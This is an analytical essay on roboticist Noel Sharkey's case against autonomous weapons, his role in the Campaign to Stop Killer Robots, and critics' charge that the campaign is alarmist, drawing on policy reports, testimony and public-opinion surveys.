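# Noel Sharkey's influence on autonomous weapons policy and the criticisms of the campaign for a ban

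## Sharkey's argument and what the campaign asks for

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, has publicly warned against such weapons since 2007. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began its public work in April 2013, wants governments to prohibit these weapons, which it calls "killer robots", by treaty. Sharkey's case for a ban combines claims about what computers can do with claims about law and morality. Better machines could invalidate some of the technical claims, but they would not affect most of the legal and moral ones.

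Sharkey came to the subject from robotics. For some fifteen years he worked on robots that learn using neural networks, studying how a robot locates itself, how a robotic arm's controller adapts when someone moves its sensors, and how a robot learns to steer around obstacles. British television audiences knew him as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a contest between home-built fighting machines. He turned to the ethics of robots, particularly military ones, in 2005 and opened a press campaign with an article in the Guardian in August 2007, according to *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a case study the University of Sheffield submitted to promote its own work in Britain's national research assessment. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that he chairs.

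### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In June 2023, Sharkey gave the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee his preferred definition of an autonomous weapon, which he took from the United States: a system that, once activated, can select targets and kill them without further human supervision (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His concern is who performs the "critical functions" of identifying the target and deciding to kill, so an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself can still fall outside the definition.

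The proposed ban would not cover remotely piloted drones, because people decide when they fire. In the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, Sharkey described a 2002 strike in which a Predator drone steered itself above a car full of al-Qaida suspects, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to fire the missiles. He thought such a strike carried the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike.

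*Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (Sharkey, 2008) reviews the published plans of the US military, which then had more than 4,000 ground robots in Iraq, most of them for bomb disposal. A human still controlled every use of lethal force, but Sharkey expected that to change, which concerned him. *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (Sharkey, 2010) describes the planned move from a "man in the loop", who decides on each attack, to a "man on the loop", who supervises, and then to full autonomy. Autonomy appeals to the military because remote control needs many support staff, as *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) points out, and one soldier cannot steer several robots at once.

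Automatic defensive systems are harder to separate from autonomous weapons. The Phalanx gun on warships detects and shoots down incoming missiles without a person selecting them first. The one-line definition, read literally, covers it. Richard Moyes, then coordinating the campaign, acknowledged to the Lords committee that missile defences share the basic structure of an autonomous weapon, but said he considered them effectively controlled and did not want to ban them.

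Sharkey decides whether a weapon counts as autonomous by what it fires on. He calls Phalanx and similar systems SARMO weapons, for "sense and react to military objects", and accepts them as necessary protection. His test case was MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells. He said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, it could also locate where a shell came from. If the system then fired on that place automatically, it might hit a village, and he would count it as an autonomous weapon. His working definition therefore adds to the short one the condition that people are among the likely targets.

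### Stupid machines

Sharkey worries about machines with limited intelligence. In the 2008 newsletter he called them "not bright enough to be called stupid", and in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) he complained that the military got its view of AI from science fiction. He dismisses fears of superintelligence. When AI experts and public figures signed a statement in 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI, he replied, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one", and attributed most of the real risks to people believing the hype. Many AI researchers disagree with him. His argument about weapons does not depend on this view, since it concerns machines that armies might deploy long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

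### Distinction

The laws of war require attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants. Lawyers call this rule distinction, though Sharkey often calls it discrimination. The rule also protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) lists three things a robot would need in order to comply but does not have.

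Sharkey argues that autonomous weapons lack three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. The first is adequate sensing. Cameras, infrared sensors and lasers may detect that something is a human being but little more, and he notes that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting their hoods up. The second is a usable definition of a civilian. A programmer could tell a computer not to shoot civilians only by specifying in a programming language what a civilian is. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as a person who is not a combatant, and adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. A programmer could perhaps turn that last clause into a default of holding fire, but against insurgents without uniforms such a weapon would hardly ever shoot. The third, which Sharkey thinks is furthest off, is common sense about the battlefield,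 the ability to work out what people are doing and why. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes the same point with the example of a frightened civilian, whom a soldier must tell apart from an attacker by reading intentions.

Existing weapons show what Sharkey means by a weak form of discrimination. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if it is not a friendly one. It cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft battery or the roof of a school. Sharkey (2009) also describes the American BLU-108 in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*. It releases four warheads that search for hot objects with the profile of a vehicle, so they would hit buses if the weapon were dropped over a town instead of a tank column. The person who chooses where to drop it has to distinguish military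 targets from civilian ones, and can do so because the weapon covers only about 820 feet in each direction, whereas a mobile robot can travel as far as its fuel or battery lasts.

Sharkey acknowledges that this premise depends on the state of technology. In 2012 he thought limited discrimination might be possible in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable. He conceded in a footnote that a "black swan event" could change his mind. Machine vision has since advanced much faster than that timetable. In 2023 he told the Lords committee about a Kalashnikov targeting system that learns its targets from examples.

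He also now said less about cameras and more about training. Developers train a system on examples and test it on new examples of the same general kind, but a battlefield keeps producing situations that nobody anticipated. Better sensors would not solve this problem, though a system that coped well with unfamiliar situations would. Another option is to keep the weapon away from hard cases. For example, targeting is far less demanding for a machine on a stretch of open sea with only warships on it than on a street. Sparrow, a philosopher who founded ICRAC with Sharkey, accepts in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous targeting has a stronger ethical case in restricted settings than critics tend to admit.

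### The coffin in the alley

Sharkey's best example is about marines who held their fire against men they had correctly identified as insurgents. He told the Lords committee that US marines in Afghanistan caught a group of insurgents in an alleyway and raised their guns, then noticed that the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their weapons, took off their helmets, bowed their heads and let the funeral pass. He gave no source for the story, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration than as evidence.

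If an autonomous weapon with perfect sensors had been in the alley, it would have correctly identified the men as enemy fighters. None had surrendered or was wounded, so under the rule of distinction they were lawful targets. Sharkey thinks the weapon would probably have killed them all. An engineer might then add a rule against firing on people who carry coffins, and recognizing coffins could well be easy. Sharkey replies that all insurgents would then carry coffins. The marines instead judged that this funeral was real and that it mattered, which gave an enemy no such rule to exploit.

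The law did not oblige them to hold fire, so the example is weak evidence that machines would commit war crimes. It better supports a claim Sharkey (2011) had already made in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, that even with a precise definition of a civilian and sensors that could apply it, killing an enemy combatant is not always appropriate. Soldiers' restraint goes beyond what the law demands, and an army that replaced them with rule-following machines would lose that restraint.

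### Proportionality

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal under the rule of proportionality if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. In his 2012 paper, Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to limit the damage once someone has decided to attack, by choosing a suitable munition and aiming it well. Software already helps with this. Sharkey writes that in an attack near a school with 200 children, it might limit the deaths to 50 when a different bomb would have killed all the children.

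The hard problem is deciding whether to attack in the first place. To decide this, a program would have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage using a common measure, which the laws of war don't provide. It would also have to discount the advantage by the chance that the intelligence is wrong. Sharkey recalls a case, reported by the journalist Seymour Hersh, in which CIA drone operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired. The missile killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal.

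Humans made that mistake, and commanders have no metric either. Sharkey admits that they make a subjective judgement, almost daily, because they have to. The lack of a metric therefore cannot show by itself that a machine would do worse. Sharkey also claims that the judgement belongs to an experienced commander who knows the situation and will answer for the result. Better machines would estimate blast damage more accurately and might predict what most commanders would decide, but they would not find a correct metric for weighing lives against military advantage, because none exists. Better technology would therefore weaken this premise only in part, and what remains depends heavily on accountability.

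### Accountability

Nobody can punish a robot. Sharkey compares threatening one to telling a washing machine that you will break its door off if it does not remove the stains. Blame could fall on the commander who sent the weapon out, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved it, but any of them could blame another or suggest that the enemy had tampered with the weapon. Sharkey thinks it is unfair to blame the commander automatically for being the last person to handle it.

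The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, object that trials are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Sharkey answers that without accountability many more civilians could be in danger. Neither side had much evidence. Legislators could also close part of the accountability gap by deciding in advance who is liable, whether or not that choice is fair.

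Technical progress does little to weaken this premise. A more reliable weapon would make fewer lethal errors, but it would be as hard as before to hold anyone responsible for each one. How much the premise can support is a separate question, since it rests on a norm about responsibility. In ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a member of the group openly says that when ICRAC demanded that at least one human being be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision, it was declaring a new principle and did not claim to have proved it.

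### Delegating the decision to kill

The last premise is moral and does not depend on facts about computers. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*, a briefing that seems to date from about 2014, Sharkey writes that delegating the decision to kill to a machine "crosses a fundamental moral line". He had earlier tried out the idea in *Killing Made Easy* by imagining a robot that knew every rule of war and could, "by some mysterious means", discriminate as well as a human. He argued that it still could not be ethical in the way a person can, because real situations require interpreting rules as well as following them.

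The strength of this moral argument is that no improvement in machines can refute it. But it persuades only people who are already inclined to accept it. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, explains in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014) that he hopes autonomous weapons will reduce civilian casualties. If he turned out to be right, anyone who still opposed the weapons on moral grounds would have to accept extra civilian deaths. Sharkey mostly avoids that choice by doubting that weapons capable of reducing casualties will exist.

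Sharkey has shifted the emphasis among his premises over the years. In 2009 he wanted states to ban or severely restrict deployment until they had discussed how the weapons might pass an "innocents discrimination test", a position that could allow a weapon that passed. In 2012 he called for a total ban on development, citing distinction, proportionality and accountability. By 2023 he named the delegation of the decision to kill as a key factor. Progress in AI is less of a threat to this later position than to the earlier one.

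### The campaign's demand and the CCW

The campaign initially asked for a new legally binding treaty to prohibit, in the words of Sharkey's briefing, "the development, production and use" of fully autonomous weapons, and for meaningful human control over all weapons. The ban was to be pre-emptive, taking effect before armies used the weapons widely. The campaign's standard of meaningful human control requires enough human understanding and judgement over each attack to make it a human decision. Sharkey later divided human control into levels.

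By 2023 the request had become more detailed. Moyes told the Lords committee that the campaign wanted to prohibit weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, such as a system that keeps learning new targets after its release, and weapons that target people. As an example of the second kind, he cited the sentry guns on the Korean border, which could attack people automatically, though their operators did not use them that way. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal but regulated. Users would have to understand what will trigger a weapon and be able to limit how long it operates and over how large an area.

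Governments that oppose a treaty often say that existing law is enough, and point to Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Sharkey supports these reviews but told the committee that only about twelve states can carry them out. He also thinks they are close to impossible for autonomous weapons, because no formal method exists for proving how such a system will behave, and laboratory tests cannot reproduce a battlefield, especially one where the enemy's systems are unknown.

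States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention, agreed in 1980, is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including one that bans blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text or weaken it. Paddy Walker, a military researcher who gave evidence alongside Sharkey, said that Russia was in effect setting the scope and pace of the talks, and that China and Russia could talk for days about what "meaningful" means. One advantage of consensus is that any protocol that passed would have the agreement of the states most likely to build the weapons.

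Sharkey had doubts about using the CCW before the talks began. He wrote in 2012 that a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, so the CCW might be able to list autonomous weapons only once they existed, and that arming a robot would be a simple last step. He thought the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were a more promising model. Coalitions of non-governmental organisations had pushed for both, and 133 states signed the landmine treaty and 107 adopted the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and China were not among them.

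## How much Sharkey did to put killer robots on the agenda

The evidence for Sharkey's influence is strongest for his role in drawing public attention to autonomous weapons. He also mattered to the campaign for a ban, but professional campaigners with their own reasons to act decided when it began. His effect on getting governments to discuss the weapons was mostly indirect.

### From a newspaper article to the UN

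Other academics raised concerns about killer robots before Sharkey did. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, dates academic concern to 2004. Sharkey called for international rules in a Guardian article in August 2007. The political scientists Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write in *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019) that he began asking states for a "global code of conduct" that year.

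Within months Sharkey went further and proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules protecting noncombatants, as Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* reported in February 2008. At about the same time he gave a keynote address to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. According to Times Higher Education, he warned there that the world was taking the first steps towards a robot arms race. In September 2009 he founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow.

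The subject reached the UN through its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings. In 2010 the rapporteur, Philip Alston, devoted part of a UN report to lethal robots. He wrote that human rights and humanitarian bodies had left the concerns "almost entirely unexamined", and he called for a group of experts to study them. His successor, Christof Heyns, repeated that proposal in his April 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and asked states to suspend some work on the weapons through national moratoria.

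Between those reports, on 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* and called for a ban. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued the first national policy on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013. On 30 May states discussed the weapons in an international forum for the first time, as Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) records. On 15 November the states in the CCW agreed to hold a four-day expert meeting the following year.

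### Public attention

The fullest case for Sharkey's influence comes from his own university, Sheffield. British universities periodically submit their research to a national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each gets. Part of the score depends on the research's effects outside academia, and Sheffield submitted Sharkey's work on autonomous weapons as an example of such effects in both 2014 and 2021. The university chose which facts to present and collected letters of support from people who had worked with him or heard his briefings. People asked for such letters rarely play down a professor's influence, so the facts that outsiders can check deserve more weight than the praise.

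For the 2014 assessment, the University of Sheffield counted more than 340 articles and appearances by Sharkey in print, radio, television and online media in over 50 countries. Journalists sought him out throughout 2009. His appearances fell in 2010, which the university attributes to other experts becoming available, and rose to a new peak in 2013. The 2009 coverage is better evidence of his own influence than the later peak, because no campaign existed yet to generate coverage.

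Sharkey was better placed than most academics to reach the public. Television viewers knew him from *Robot Wars*, and from 2004 to 2010 he held a fellowship from a British research council to engage the public with science. The Register's *AI prof* (2008) mocked him for issuing "another robopocalypse warning", and the word "another" suggests that its readers had already heard from him.

Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, wrote in a letter for Sheffield that Sharkey had brought the issues to the public "in a way that would not have happened without him". She was not a neutral judge, since she was a leading figure in the campaign, and Sheffield offered no polling to show how many people had noticed. Carpenter, writing in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* about a year after the launch, described autonomous weapons as something "about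 which the public is barely aware". By then Sharkey had certainly reached journalists and, through them, people who follow military technology, but perhaps few others.

### Who called them killer robots

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen wrongly write that Williams coined the phrase "killer robots", which Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's first coordinator, credited to her in an interview with them. Sparrow (2007) had used it as the title of a philosophy paper about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. Newspapers and websites were using it by early 2008, and by August 2009 Sharkey had written an article called "March of the killer robots". When Williams called for a ban in April 2011, she wrote of "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons".

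Wareham may have meant that Williams chose the phrase for the campaign. Williams commented extensively on the draft of *Losing Humanity*, whose subtitle is *The Case against Killer Robots*. Sharkey helped spread the phrase in the press, but he did not introduce it either.

### Why campaigning organisations took it up

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, studied why campaigners take up some weapons and ignore others. She compared landmines and blinding lasers, which states had banned, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, for which nobody was seriously considering a ban. She argued that whether campaigners take up an issue depends mainly on whether the best-connected organisations choose it, not on how hard the people who first raise it push. These gatekeepers, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, have the contacts and standing to bring others along.

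Autonomous weapons became one of Carpenter's main cases. In 2009, many senior people in disarmament organisations were bemused by the subject. They pointed out that wars posed far more serious threats to people and that nobody had yet built these weapons. One of them said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda. In Carpenter's account, this began to change when the president of the Red Cross, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed the weapons in a speech in September 2011, and changed much more when Human Rights Watch called for a ban. She thinks people like Sharkey are necessary to get an issue onto the agenda, but are rarely enough on their own.

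Parts of this account do not fit the record well. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action. He said that a weapon's ability to tell targets apart would depend on its sensors and programming, and asked his audience to consider that such weapons might harm fewer civilians. The Red Cross did not back new prohibitions until 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *International Committee Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021). The publication of *Losing Humanity* cannot have prompted the first organisations to join, since seven of them had agreed to form a coalition a month earlier, though they may have known what Human Rights Watch was planning.

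Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute the timing to competition among professional campaigners. They interviewed campaigners and mapped the links between organisations' websites for six disarmament campaigns, and found that the same small group of people ran one campaign after another. When a campaign winds down, these people look for another weapon to campaign against, one that suits their skills and contacts. Organisations also try to get involved early, because whoever starts a campaign largely decides how to present the issue and who may join.

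Richard Moyes, one of the campaign's spokespeople at its launch, was working at Landmine Action, a London charity, in March 2008. Oneindia's *Anti-landmine campaigners to protest against "war robots"* (2008) reported that the charity wanted a treaty against autonomous robots like the one against landmines. Moyes found little support for the idea among his colleagues, and most people in the field were still busy with the campaign against cluster munitions. The treaty banning cluster munitions came into force in August 2010. The next year Moyes and Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the cluster munitions campaign, founded Article 36, which publicly called for a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012.

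Human Rights Watch had listed the subject in an internal planning memo in October 2011. Wareham recalled that staff passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". Soon after Article 36 made its call, Human Rights Watch began work on *Losing Humanity*. This order of events suggests rivalry but doesn't prove it. The memo, written a month after Kellenberger's speech, fits Carpenter's account just as well. Either way, the established organisations acted when it suited them, after Sharkey had spent years asking them to.

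He had more influence over what they said once they acted. *Losing Humanity* cites him on 17 of its pages. The director of Human Rights Watch's arms division wrote to Sheffield that Sharkey's work had been "hugely influential" in the report and that its recommendations reflected his research. Human Rights Watch had long experience with the laws of war but much less with robotics, and Sharkey could explain why a machine would struggle to tell a civilian from a combatant.

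### Did the campaigners turn regulation into a ban?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also argue that the professionals changed the goal. They say ICRAC wanted states to regulate autonomous weapons, which would have led to technical debates where its members had the advantage. Human Rights Watch and Article 36 preferred a ban on humanitarian grounds, because they knew how to campaign for one. Wareham said, "We don't do arms control."

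ICRAC's documents contradict the claim that it wanted only regulation. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to discuss "the prohibition of the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous unmanned systems". In October 2010 most participants at an expert workshop in Berlin, including Sharkey, endorsed a statement that an arms control regime should prohibit such weapons. Heyns wrote in 2013 that ICRAC's founders had formed it to promote a ban.

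The professional campaigners narrowed the demand. The Berlin statement also called for limits on remotely controlled weapons, including their range, payload and the number each state could field, and for a ban on robotic weapons in space. The campaign asked only for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. That was easier to explain, and states that relied on armed drones could consider it without giving them up.

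### Founder or invited guest

The University of Sheffield's 2021 submission, *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, calls Sharkey a co-founder of the campaign. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give a different impression. They date the founding meeting to 17 November 2012 and do not include ICRAC in their list of the seven organisations present. Wareham told them that Human Rights Watch first talked to organisations it knew from the cluster munitions campaign and eventually contacted Sharkey.

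The campaign's own papers from 2013 are more reliable on this point than Wareham's 2017 interview, because campaigners wrote them within about a year of the meeting. The launch press release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), dates the meeting to 19 October 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists ICRAC among the seven organisations that met in New York that month. Wareham's memory is compatible with both documents if the invitation to Sharkey came before October. ICRAC was therefore probably a founding member of a coalition that Human Rights Watch had initiated.

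The coalition grew quickly, from seven organisations in October 2012 to 48 in 23 countries by the end of 2013. Sheffield counted 172 in 65 countries by 2020, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* now gives more than 300. The university treats this growth as part of Sharkey's impact. More specifically, a campaign leader wrote that his presentations to potential donors had helped raise a significant amount of money, which paid for members from poorer countries to attend UN meetings. But her letter is confidential, and the university does not say how much he helped raise.

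Membership is also a weak measure of commitment. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom sat on the campaign's steering committee, but when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen checked the League's disarmament website in 2017, they found "killer robots" 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times. Wareham told them the same year that funding was dropping off.

### Governments

The strongest testimony that Sharkey influenced the UN comes from Alston, who wrote to Sheffield that Sharkey's work had been "highly influential" in all the major efforts to influence policy on the subject, including his own 2010 report and Heyns's in 2013. The reports' footnotes suggest a smaller role. Alston's report cites two articles by Sharkey among eleven works, along with two by Sparrow and a book by Arkin, who hopes such weapons will spare civilians. Heyns's discussion of definitions cites Sharkey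 alongside Arkin and one other study. But an author may not footnote what he learned in conversation, and Alston knows best what influenced him.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots writes that no government had expressed concern about autonomous weapons until late 2012. After Heyns presented his report in May 2013, 20 states spoke about them at the UN Human Rights Council. Another 15 gave their views for the first time at the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn.

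France then did much to determine where the talks would take place. Barbé and Badell, in *The European Union and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, write that France, with the support of the EU delegation, proposed moving the subject from the Human Rights Council to the CCW because it was legally and technically complex. The French ambassador chaired the CCW's meeting in November and proposed a deliberately broad mandate. Any state could have blocked it, but none did. It was easy to agree to, since it committed them only to four days of discussion.

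Sharkey may have had some influence on the French government. An adviser at the French defence ministry wrote to Sheffield that Sharkey regularly addressed French military and government audiences, and that without him the global debate would not have had such a high profile. The adviser did not credit him with France's proposal. Sharkey had publicly doubted that the CCW was the right place for a ban, so France's choice of forum was probably not his idea.

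At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, Sharkey debated Arkin before delegates from 87 countries. Sharkey (2014) announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its aim, an international discussion. Only five states at the meeting called for a ban.

For the years after 2013, Sheffield relies partly on a count of the states that mentioned autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly:

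| Year | States raising the issue |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 16 |
| 2014 | 23 |
| 2015 | 32 |
| 2016 | 36 |
| 2017 | 34 |
| 2018 | 49 |
| 2019 | 42 |
| 2020 | 37 |

The University of Sheffield stresses the rise from 16 to 37, but the number peaked in 2018 and then fell for two years. States that opposed a ban could also raise the issue, so the count measures attention to the issue, not support for a ban. Nor does it show how much of that attention was due to Sharkey rather than to other campaigners or to events such as the 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a preventive ban.

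The university also claims that a report Sharkey wrote in 2018 led diplomats to include meaningful human control in their draft guiding principles. The report may have affected the wording, but according to Barbé and Badell, delegations were already trying to define human control by 2016, when France objected that "meaningful" was too imprecise and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

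In Britain, Sharkey had access to politicians but did not win the government's support for a ban. He briefed several groups of parliamentarians, and the chair of one wrote that his research had prompted a House of Commons debate in June 2013. He later gave evidence to the House of Lords as well. Britain was the only state to oppose a ban publicly at the Human Rights Council in May 2013, and it repeated its opposition in 2015.

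### Without Sharkey

A campaign would probably have started within a few years of 2013 even without Sharkey. After 2010 the professional campaigners had time for a new issue. Williams called for a ban in April 2011, and the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and military robots the following month. The Pentagon must already have been working on its policy when *Losing Humanity* appeared. Altmann, Asaro and Sparrow could have supplied much of the expertise, though probably with less press coverage. The campaign would have lacked one of its most effective spokespeople.

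The main uncertainty is what first interested Moyes in autonomous weapons. Landmine Action's plans became public in March 2008, a few weeks after Sharkey's warnings had appeared in the press. If those warnings gave Moyes the idea, Sharkey indirectly prompted Article 36's call for a ban and perhaps *Losing Humanity*, and without him the campaign might have begun years later. But Moyes could also have come to the subject through landmines, which kill without anyone choosing the victim. In that case, Sharkey mainly gave the campaigners better arguments and a larger audience for a campaign they would have run anyway.

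## The charge that the campaign is alarmist

Critics accused campaigners of scaremongering before the campaign launched. They claim that the name "killer robots" frightens people, that campaigners exaggerate a distant danger, and that a ban would prohibit weapons that might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Surveys lend little support to the first claim, but the other two are harder to dismiss.

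### The name

Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the national security site Lawfare, called an email appeal from Human Rights Watch "quite extreme in its rhetoric and tone" in *Human Rights Watch Campaign on Killer Robots* (Wittes, 2013). Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch replied that it was a fundraising email meant to build grassroots support. He conceded that some of its phrases were imprecise and wrote, "We are far from having 'killer robots' deployed on the battlefield."

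The law professor Gregory McNeal did not accept that excuse. In a Forbes column quoted in *Greg McNeal on Human Rights Watch and "Killer Robots"* (Wittes, 2013), he pointed out that Human Rights Watch's experts used the same language under their own names. One of them had written that killer robots must be stopped before "their march from science fiction to reality becomes irreversible". McNeal, who was not writing about Sharkey, accused the organisation of using "scare tactics" to simplify complex legal, moral and technical questions.

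McNeal was right that campaigners had chosen the phrase deliberately. To test whether it frightened people, Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans in May 2013 how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half of them read a question in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". YouGov also asked whether they supported the campaign, calling it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" for one half and describing it to the other half as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

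Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and that the small difference fell within the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons whichever version they read, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment could not distinguish a gap of less than roughly six percentage points from chance, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one.

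Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in International Studies Quarterly in 2018, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They had asked people which science-fiction films and series they had seen, with half the sample answering before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. Across the whole sample, reminding people of the films first did not increase opposition, as it should have if Hollywood was behind it. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, especially when the film questions came first, but they may differ from other people in many ways besides what they watch. The data seem to come from the 2013 survey. If so, the paper is not an independent replication.

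These surveys cannot show where the fear of such weapons came from. Paul Scharre wondered in his book whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted in ICDS 2018). Almost everyone in the sample had grown up with such films, and rewording a question does not remove their influence. The surveys also did not test journalists and diplomats, who mattered more to the campaign than the average American. Carpenter's contacts among campaigners told her that the name was always meant mainly to get the media's attention, and she thought it had worked.

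Later polls found similar opposition without using the name. In December 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and 61% were opposed and 22% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). The campaign commissioned that poll, but academics with no such stake have since found a similar pattern. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI overall, which surprised the researchers and is hard to reconcile with the idea that a general dread of AI drives the opposition.

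The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that 48% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 38% favoured them when he gave no context, but support rose when he presented the weapons as necessary (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter objected, also on Duck of Minerva, that he had given people only reasons to approve, such as protecting American troops, and no reasons to worry, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She is right that the test was one-sided, but it still suggests that public opposition is weaker than the campaign's polls imply, and that governments could reduce it by arguing that they need the weapons.

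### How near the danger is

Sharkey has spent years denying that he is describing the Terminator. In a December 2012 Guardian column, he wrote that there was "not even a whiff of Skynet", the computer network that turns on humanity in the films. Robots and Avatars reprints part of the column in *'America's mindless killer robots must be stopped' by Noel Sharkey* (2012). One of the campaign's first statements quoted him making the same point. According to the bibliography civilresistance.info, his 2017 article for New Internationalist aimed to dispel "five myths" about autonomous weapons.

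Sharkey can still be alarming. In his 2020 Scientific American article, *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, he again ruled out self-aware humanoid robots but imagined a war in 2040. A sensor fault makes a Russian robot tank shoot down an airliner, and NATO's autonomous weapons respond within ten seconds. After 22 minutes, swarms of tanks are approaching Helsinki, Kyiv and four other capitals, both sides have lost contact with their weapons, and "fingers are itching on nuclear buttons".

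The mechanism behind this story is more plausible than the story itself. Armies keep their combat software secret, so nobody can test in advance how two opposing systems will react to each other. Sharkey's example is two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs responded to each other's prices. With no maximum set, the programs raised the price of an out-of-print book about flies from around $50 to more than $23 million within a week. An army could set limits on its weapons, such as how far they may travel or how long they may fight, and Sharkey's scenario requires those limits to be missing or to fail on both sides at once. His warning about accidental escalation is reasonable, but he presents the most frightening version of it.

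*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) argues that this kind of alarm has hurt the campaign. Solovyeva and Hynek, security scholars in Prague, do not dispute the case for a ban, and they accept that the campaign has strongly stigmatized the weapons. They ask why ten years had passed without a treaty, when stigma had helped to ban landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers much faster. They answer that autonomous weapons are unusually complicated and that the public already knows a false version of them from films. Campaigners and their allies then tied the weapons to other fears, including weapons of mass destruction, AI that turns on people, and racial and gender bias in software.

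They also argue that the message became less consistent as more groups joined. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote in 2021 that killer robots did not yet exist, while another group wrote that weapons able to select and kill people autonomously were "already here". Opponents could exploit the confusion. Russia had complained in 2017 that there were no working examples to discuss. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state, mocked activists for their "evocative 'Skynet' imagery" and denied that the world was on a slippery slope to Skynet.

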